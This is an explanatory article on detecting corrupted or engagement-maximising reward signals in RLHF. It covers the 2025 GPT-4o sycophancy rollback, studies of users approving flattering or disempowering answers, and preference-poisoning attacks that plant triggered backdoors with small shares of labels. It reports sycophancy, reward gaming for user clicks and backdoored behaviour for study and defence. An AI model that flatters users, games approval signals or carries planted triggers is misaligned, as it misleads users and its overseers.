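# Detecting corrupted or engagement-maximising reward signals in RLHF, before and after training

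## How human feedback becomes a reward, and how that reward goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as helpfulness. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical reward that the model is trained to increase. The reward tends to favour whatever people chose, including qualities that nobody meant to ask for. Auditors therefore look for faults in the reward signal before and after a model trains on it.

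RLHF is no longer the whole of what happens to a model after its initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he updated in September 2026, describes three kinds of later training. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, where RLHF belongs, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks where a program can check the answer. If a program's reward is skewed, someone wrote a bad check. If a reward learned from people is skewed, the skew is a footprint of the feedback, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.)

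### From comparisons to a trained model

The classic RLHF recipe has three stages, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still a good guide to them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The result is a policy, meaning a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses.

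In the second stage, which collects preferences, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label saying which one the rater preferred. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, so they often had to guess what the writer had wanted.

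A reward model then learns to predict these labels. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, the score of a response. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts a reward gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To make the recorded labels as probable as possible, training adjusts $r$ to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one.

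The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes no prediction, so *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats rewards that differ by such an amount as equivalent. A score of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

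In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the policy near the reference policy, normally the model from the first stage, because the reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what it trained on. The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

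$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, the ideal trained policy $\pi^*$ takes the probability that the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gave to response $y$ and multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A small $\beta$ means a weak leash. With $\beta = 0.25$, a reward gap of 1.0 multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^4$, or about 55. Real training only approximates this optimum. (Readers who go on to Shapira and colleagues should know that their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation.)

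Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. This leaves a loss in which the policy is the only unknown, and ordinary training on preference pairs can minimise it. The method is simpler to implement and trains more steadily, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). The policy still learns from the same labels. An auditor has no reward model to examine, but can in principle recover the implicit reward from the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

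### Why random errors matter less than consistent ones

Every preference dataset contains labels that a careful judge would reverse, but most are not worth finding. Suppose response A's true reward is 1.0 higher than response B's, so that raters choose A in 73% of comparisons. If 10% of the labels are then flipped at random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269, or 68.5%. A reward model trained on these labels learns a smaller gap of about 0.78, but still ranks A higher. A random flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies A's lead over 50% by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

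Experiments support this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy on held-out pairs. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but did not reverse, as in the arithmetic. In a larger simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the scaling trend from the clean data persisted with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels may require more comparisons before the errors average out.

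Uniform random flipping is a simplifying assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes, probably more realistically, that raters err mostly when two responses are close in quality. Such errors should do even less harm, since a wrong label matters least when the responses are nearly tied.

Consistent rater errors can reverse which answer is preferred. If a correction is truly better by 0.5 than a wrong answer that endorses the user's mistaken belief, the wrong answer should win 38% of comparisons. But if raters give agreement with the user a constant bonus of 1.0, the wrong answer's score relative to the correction rises from −0.5 to +0.5, and it wins 62%. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

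The last training stage widens the difference between the two cases. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.25 and the reference policy produces both responses equally often. Random flipping lowers the better response's share from 98% to 96%. The agreement bonus raises the worse response's share from 12% to 88%.

Much smaller biases can matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, and each of those labels is 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of response, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the fitted reward gap moves by 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, that multiplies the odds of that kind of response by about 3.3. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured whether stress shifts preference labels at all. Whether or not it does,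 raters who share a vendor, a rulebook and a schedule may also share their errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so agreement among colleagues is weak evidence that a label is right.

### Poisoned labels, biased labels and engagement signals

A poisoned label is a preference pair that someone inserted or altered on purpose to change what the model learns. Altering 500 pairs out of 100,000 moves any dataset-wide average by at most half a percentage point, far less than the ordinary disagreement between raters. But if all 500 concern one kind of prompt, and honest raters labelled only a handful of prompts like it, the planted labels outnumber the honest ones there and can reverse the ranking. Searching for poisoned labels therefore means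 looking for a small group of pairs that conflicts with the rest of the data, because overall quality statistics will not reveal it.

Knowing who supplied each label helps, up to a point. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version of Bradley-Terry in which every annotator has a trust parameter that multiplies the score gap. The parameter is positive for annotators who follow the shared ranking, near zero for those who guess, and negative for those who systematically reverse it. Reversing the signs of all the scores and trust parameters together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot separate honest raters from saboteurs. Telling them apart requires assuming that most raters are honest or having some labels of known quality. An attacker who labels honestly nearly everywhere would still get a positive trust parameter.

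Biased labels, which may be numerous, are sincere preferences that systematically favour something other than the intended quality. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive of 23 features, though no single feature shifted the chance of preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also favoured. Because these effects are so small, the bias can be detected only across thousands of pairs.

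A small bias in the labels can still lead a reward model to score wrong answers above correct ones. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raising n made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

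A result in the same paper shows why counting wins can mislead. The average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses depends on the average log-odds of their comparisons, and log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. For example, if an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time and loses to a tenth 99% of the time, it wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average reward gap is about −0.1.

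Engagement signals record approval, continued use or return visits, and a reward based on them can go wrong even when no label is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on a chatbot's message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions, which is excellent by the usual standard. But the model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely give refusals a Love reaction, and filtering the training data barely helped.

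The most aggressive setting for training on this signal gave Love a weight of 0.3, helpfulness 0.7 and safety 0.3. The resulting model raised Love reactions by 28% in a live test, but its offline scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Han and colleagues also report that over-optimised models began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Checking the labels for mistakes would have found none, because the users really did click the heart. The error, if it is one, is treating the click as a measure of how well the model served them. The best-known public case of approval signals making a model worse is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

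Sometimes engagement is the declared goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta refined social chatbots over 15 generations with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and reports gains of up to 19.4% in the depth of user engagement. Most of the reward came from paid annotators who ranked responses by how engaging they were. Predictions of user behaviour, such as whether someone would carry on chatting within ten minutes, were secondary because the raw signals were noisy. A preference dataset can therefore look ordinary and contain no clicks, but still encode an engagement objective because raters were instructed to reward engagement.

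### Four places to look, and the access each requires

The earliest place to detect an engagement signal is the source of the feedback: the rater instructions, the user action that counts as "positive", and the weight each reward receives in training. It is also the most direct place, since the labels themselves are accurate. An auditor needs the developer's internal documents and product logs, and preferably the right to compare the signal with a separate measure of how users fared. Outsiders seldom get any of this, and Meta's published accounts of its two projects are unusually detailed.

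Examining the labels requires the preference pairs, including the text of both responses. Several datasets are public, but Shen and colleagues note that reports on leading models disclose little or nothing about the preference data used to train them. Released datasets are also incomplete. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available and rater identities less reliably, while workload, task assignments and what a rater had seen earlier are usually missing. Without rater identities, nobody can estimate a trust score for each rater.

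Testing a reward model requires only the ability to submit chosen prompts and responses and read the scores. Shapira and colleagues could therefore run their test on public reward models from outside, without the labels. With access to the weights, a tester can do more, such as inspect the model's activations, which are its internal numerical states as it processes text. A model trained by DPO has no separate reward model to query. The nearest substitute is to compare the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy assign to the same response, which requires access to both policies.

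Anyone who can send prompts to the trained model can study its behaviour. Token probabilities, weights and earlier checkpoints allow closer study, but outsiders often have only a public chat window, which reveals the least about what caused the behaviour. A model that is too eager to validate its users may have learned this from biased raters, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list other explanations for differences in emotional style between models, including deliberate design and the hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation.

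## Checking whether user approval tracks user benefit

Before a team trains a model on users' clicks, it can check whether the responses that get more clicks also leave users better off. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT in April 2025 suggests that teams should do this check.

### Vetting a feedback source

The first step is to write down what the metric records, including who acts, when, and what they know at that moment. A thumbs-up comes from a user who chose to rate, often just after reading the answer and before acting on it, and usually with no second answer to compare it with. A return visit is even more ambiguous, since people may come back because the last answer solved their problem or because it didn't.

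The next step is to choose an outcome that represents the user's interest, and to commit to it before seeing any results. Some requests have an obvious outcome to check, such as whether the code ran or the date was right. Personal advice has no agreed correct answer, so the candidates are the user's own later verdict, a change in what the user believes or does, and the judgement of people with no stake in the matter.

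Next, measure approval and outcome on the same conversations. A plain correlation across conversations isn't enough, because easy requests tend to end in both a thumbs-up and a good result whatever the model writes. Preference training responds only to differences between responses to the same prompt, so the useful comparison is between two kinds of response, say an affirming one and a critical one, given at random to similar users. For a group of users or topics $g$, let

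$$\Delta_A(g) = \bar A_{\text{affirm}}(g) - \bar A_{\text{critical}}(g), \qquad \Delta_B(g) = \bar B_{\text{affirm}}(g) - \bar B_{\text{critical}}(g)$$

where $\bar A$ is average approval and $\bar B$ is average benefit. If the two gaps have the same sign, rewarding approval pushes the model in the right direction for that group. If people approve of the affirming response more and benefit from it less, rewarding approval pushes the wrong way.

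Measuring the gap between approval and benefit separately for each group of conversations matters because an overall figure can hide a large gap in a small group. Suppose thumbs ratings agree with the outcome in 90% of coding and factual conversations but in only 40% of conversations about relationships, which make up 5% of the total. Overall agreement is 87.5%, which looks healthy. But a language model can easily tell relationship questions from coding questions, so it can learn to flatter users only when they ask about relationships. Models trained on simulated user feedback have learned selective behaviour of this sort. Conversations are probably worth separating in advance by topic, signs of distress, and whether the user was asking for validation.

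### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT a year earlier. Its engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one candidate. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

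The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for each change's contribution. It had also seen cases in which memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

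OpenAI has not published the reward weights, but made-up ones show how an extra signal can tip the ranking towards flattery. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1.0 above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2.0 above the candid one. With 10% of the weight on thumbs and the rest on the primary reward, the candid answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With 40% on thumbs, it trails by 0.2. The ranking flips when the thumbs weight passes one third. Neither reward changes, so an engineer who inspected each one separately would miss the flip.

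Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on fixed datasets, safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, hands-on sessions with internal experts ("vibe checks"), and small A/B tests, which compare how two groups of users behave when given different versions of a product. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although several were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in those sessions, and no evaluation in the launch process tracked it, even though the Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI launched the model because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' subjective doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

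The A/B test was weaker evidence than it probably seemed, because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the update had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A win on that metric shows that training worked, but it is little evidence that the reward was a good one. Testing that would have required a measure from outside the training signal.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, in a product with about 500 million weekly users. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

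OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes address the failure fairly directly. The first post's promise to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting feedback is more doubtful. It covers a longer period but still measures satisfaction, and people can stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that agrees with them.

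### A/B tests select for engagement too

In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the spring model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which lists usage patterns among its A/B metrics, but it gives return visits a larger role in the decision. OpenAI also describes a less specific warning, recalling a vague feeling among testers, while the Times describes an objection from a team.

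The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine went to hospital and three died. Case reports like these show outcomes that a count of return visits leaves out, but they can't show how often such crises happen or how many a different model would have prevented.

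A company can end up with an engagement-maximising model without ever putting engagement into a training reward. It only has to build several candidates and release whichever one brings users back most. This is best-of-n sampling with whole models in place of responses. Suppose the candidates differ in how agreeable they are, and that agreeableness has a correlation of $\rho$ with measured retention. If both are roughly normally distributed, picking the best of $k$ candidates on retention raises agreeableness by an average of

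$$\rho \cdot m_k \ \text{standard deviations},$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (about 0.56 for two candidates and 1.16 for five). With a modest correlation of 0.3 and five candidates, each release gains 0.35 standard deviations. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next round, and the candidates vary as much as before, five releases add about 1.7. The typical model is then more agreeable than some 96% of the first round's candidates.

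In practice, developers also weigh other factors when deciding what to launch, which slows the drift. But engineers notice which changes win and propose more like them, which probably speeds it up. An auditor who inspects only the training rewards will miss this pressure. The evidence is in the launch criteria and the record of rejected candidates, which show which versions lost, on which metric, and whether a poor result on any measure of benefit could have blocked a version that won on retention.

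### How users rated potentially harmful conversations with Claude

The largest published comparison of approval with a measure of harm uses data from Anthropic's own chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. (Sharma also led the 2023 analysis of preference data described earlier.) They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of the three:

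- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the model confirms a supposed government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral verdicts to the model, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over value-laden decisions or actions, such as what to write to an ex.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose test, because it counts confusing "mild" with "moderate" as agreement, and the later comparisons depend on the boundary between those two levels. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating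 the rates as precise.

Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and the other two kinds each occurred at rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Reality distortion usually came from sycophantic validation and much less often from outright fabrication. Moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of traffic.

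Changes in rates this low are hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test. A tester needs about 31,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of severe reality distortion potential at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise of one fifth takes about 570,000 per version. If the tester chooses in advance to look only at relationship conversations, and counts moderate cases too, about 5,000 per version are enough to detect a rise of one fifth.

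Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025 to see how users felt about such conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This held for all three kinds and across topics.

In conversations with signs that the potential harm had actually occurred, approval was again above the baseline where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below the baseline where users had acted on the model's judgement in ways that didn't fit their values. Many of those users had come back to say so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message that the model had drafted. Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect harms that users have noticed, but they miss false beliefs that users still hold. Most people in the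 reality distortion cases expressed continued belief.

The conclusion is limited because users rated whole conversations, and the data don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for a verdict on their marriage may give a thumbs-up more readily than people who want help with broken code, although the consistency across topics is some evidence against this. The study compares approval between different conversations, so it never observes $\Delta_A$ directly. It gives a good reason to suspect the signal, but settling the question would require a randomised comparison.

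Whether the problem reaches training depends on how far a reward model reflects such preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic, which calls it a "preference model", had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 3,600 synthetic conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 that did so best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment. The team then applied best-of-n sampling with the preference model and compared the results with those from two artificial selectors, one that always avoided disempowering responses and one that always chose them.

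Selecting harder with the standard preference model barely changed the rate of disempowering responses, a better result than raw thumbs data would have suggested. But the preference model did not reliably pick the less disempowering responses, even though the artificial selector showed that the 32 candidates included some. The grader was noisy, sometimes giving different verdicts on responses with no apparent difference, and the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. The rate may also have risen on some prompts and fallen on others, leaving the average flat, as in Shapira and colleagues' test of sycophancy.

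### People prefer the model that takes their side

Random assignment removes the main weakness of the Claude data. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions, then tested how that endorsement affected people.

The first part used three collections of text: 3,027 requests for advice with human answers, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing problematic acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the Reddit poster in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the problematic acts. The abstract's figure, that models affirm users "49% more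 often than humans", appears to be an average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, not a ratio. According to The Decoder's description of the paper's chart, the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate, so even the least affirming model endorsed users about twice as often as people did.

The endorsement figures are less general than they sound because they count only responses that explicitly approve or disapprove, leaving out neutral ones and those that simply help. For the typical model, this kept 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, or 29%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that the models still endorsed far more often than humans did when all responses were included.

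The second part was three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had found the poster at fault, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. All ratings used scales of about seven points, and the table gives the effect of the affirming version compared with the critical one.

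| Outcome | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Real conflict (live chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

If willingness to make amends counts as the benefit, $\Delta_A$ is positive and $\Delta_B$ is negative in both columns. A reward based on rated quality or return visits would push a model towards the response that left people less willing to make amends. The second row of approval figures is also relevant to OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction. People expected to return more often to the affirming model, so a return-visit metric may well have the same bias as a thumbs-up. The experiments measured people's intention to return, though, and didn't track whether they did.

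People don't seem to notice when a chatbot is biased towards affirming them. Participants described the affirming chatbot as objective about as often as the critical one. Stanford University (2026), where most of the team works, suggests this is because the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and used neutral, academic-sounding language. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Participants who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted its source less than those who were told the same reply came from a person, but the reply swayed both groups equally.

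The design has two weaknesses as a test of whether approval tracks benefit. First, the critical chatbot in the live chat had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would prefer a supportive chatbot to one that condemns them, and the result doesn't show how a tactful, balanced answer would have compared with either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Second, nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts. For someone who had done nothing wrong, being less willing to apologise might be a good outcome. The imagined disputes did come with a verdict, and the effects there were larger.

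### Whose measure of benefit?

That last point is part of a more general objection to checking approval against benefit. Users know their own lives, and their approval is often a sound guide to whether an answer helped. OpenAI still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An outsider who overrides users' approval with his own idea of what is good for them may be paternalistic or mistaken.

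Both studies are open to this criticism. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the biologist Shaoshuai Meng agreed that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy. But in a passage quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), he questioned whether highly rated online comments or expert answers are the right standard for a chatbot. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng's team conceded that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor, assistant and neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different amount of agreement. They had also repeated the Reddit comparison with judgements from paid online workers, and the result held up. This check addresses the oddities of one forum, but not the differences between roles.

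Sharma and colleagues tried to avoid paternalism by defining harm through the user's own values. They say that deferring to someone isn't always disempowering, and that their approval figures might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their classifier still has to identify value-laden decisions from a transcript. If a shy person asks for help with a dating message, sends it, and is delighted with the result, the conversation could score highly for action distortion potential.

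The objection seems stronger against using an outside measure as the new reward than against using it as a check. Noise in a measure of benefit mostly pulls $\Delta_B$ towards zero, so it is more likely to mask a real conflict than to produce a false one. A consistently biased measure, for instance one that favours criticism and apology, can produce a false one. When approval and an outside measure conflict, it makes sense to ask the people concerned later, once they know how things turned out. If they stand by their approval, the outside measure was probably wrong for that group. But people who have adopted a delusion may also stand by their approval, so factual claims need to be checked separately.

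### Delayed outcomes and their cost

Searching transcripts for signs of regret takes the least work of any delayed measure tried so far, because it needs no new data collection. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actualised action distortion in 0.018% of conversations and of actualised reality distortion in 0.048%. These are probably lower bounds, because a user who regrets taking the model's advice is counted only if they return to the same conversation and mention it. The method requires access to private conversations, a way to analyse them without exposing users, and records that are kept long enough. Anthropic keeps standard conversations only for a limited time, so the historical part of the study used rated ones.

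Surveys cost more and give clearer answers. In the preprint, participants received $2.50 for a 12-minute survey on an imagined dispute and $4 for a 20-minute live chat. The live-chat study recruited 1,713 people to get 800 usable chats, because 881 could not recall a suitable conflict; they were also paid for their time. Payments to those who took the full live-chat survey came to a little over $3,000, before fees and staff time. That is trivial next to the cost of training a large model, so money can't be why companies don't run such a test before adding a new reward. However, participants answered the questions straight after the conversation, so the survey could not measure whether anyone later apologised.

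Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one led by Kirk and one by Luettgau, that found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social wellbeing. The title of the second, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, comes close to describing the gap between approval and benefit. Trials like these take months, and developers change their models more often than that, so the version people used may be gone by the time the results arrive.

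As a compromise, a company with many users could send a short follow-up question, such as asking people two weeks later whether they regret acting on the advice. Detecting a rise in regret from 10% to 15% between two versions would take about 700 replies per version, or 3,500 invitations per version if one person in five answers. The main problem is that the people least likely to reply may be those who have stopped using the product or who fell out with someone because of its advice. The company should report the response rate for each version and, if it can, offer to pay a random sample of the people who didn't reply to answer the question. It should also keep the answers out of the training reward, at least at first, so that they remain an independent check on the clicks.

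## Finding deliberately poisoned labels and the triggers they leave

Someone may have deliberately planted some of the preference labels that a developer buys from contractors or downloads. The planted labels are usually a small share of the data. A model trained on them can behave normally until a prompt contains the trigger, which is a certain topic or phrase.

### How little altered data was enough

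In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model praise or criticise a chosen company or group. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs to about 44,000 from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, and 3,500 to about 349,000 from a dataset built on Reddit votes. A reward model trained on the clean Anthropic data picked the preferred response in 71.8% of clean test pairs, and the poisoned models averaged the same. On the Reddit data, the clean model scored 72.6% and the poisoned models averaged 72.7%.

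The difference appeared only when the team compared a response containing the planted opinion with the response people had originally preferred. On the Anthropic data, the clean reward model chose the planted response 22% of the time, while the poisoned models chose it 88% of the time. An ordinary test set contains almost no such comparisons, so average accuracy on it doesn't reveal the change. After three rounds of best-of-n training, the planted opinion had spread to at least 10% of responses for 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. In some cases it appeared in nearly every response, whatever the question, and anyone reading a few outputs would notice it.

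Poisoning tied to a trigger is harder to spot because the model can behave almost normally when the trigger is absent. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of one preference dataset and 5% of another, then trained 22 models on them with DPO. Without the trigger, most models behaved within 2% of their clean versions. With it, models mentioned a planted name more often, by an average across four names that ranged from under 1 percentage point to 82 depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently safer.

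Other early attacks also needed only selected pairs. According to a summary by Baumgärtner and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' 2023 RLHFPoison attack made a model write longer answers by reversing selected labels. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) interprets reward models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a few readable features. It cites a DPO study by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough. Shi's team lowered a reward model's safety score by reversing a small number of labels, and its chat score hardly changed.

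*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured responses with a negative view of AI. Both models tested expressed that view more often, but still improved on the ordinary benchmark.

However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that poisoning RLHF on a fixed dataset may require adding many preference pairs. The results may differ partly because the attackers' goals differ, since changing a model's answers on one topic should take less data than changing its general behaviour.

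### Checking the labels

The easiest check is to record who supplied each label, through which vendor and when, then look for raters or batches that disagree with the rest. This doesn't require reading any responses. Among raters who agree 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, someone who reversed every label would agree with the others only 27.4% of the time, and ten shared pairs would usually be enough to expose them. But a rater who reversed one label in twenty would still agree 70.3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 3,000 of the rater's pairs that other people have also labelled. Many accounts that each plant a few pairs would be even harder to catch. For a public dataset without rater identities, comparing the download with an older copy reveals pairs that someone added later, but not those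 present from the start.

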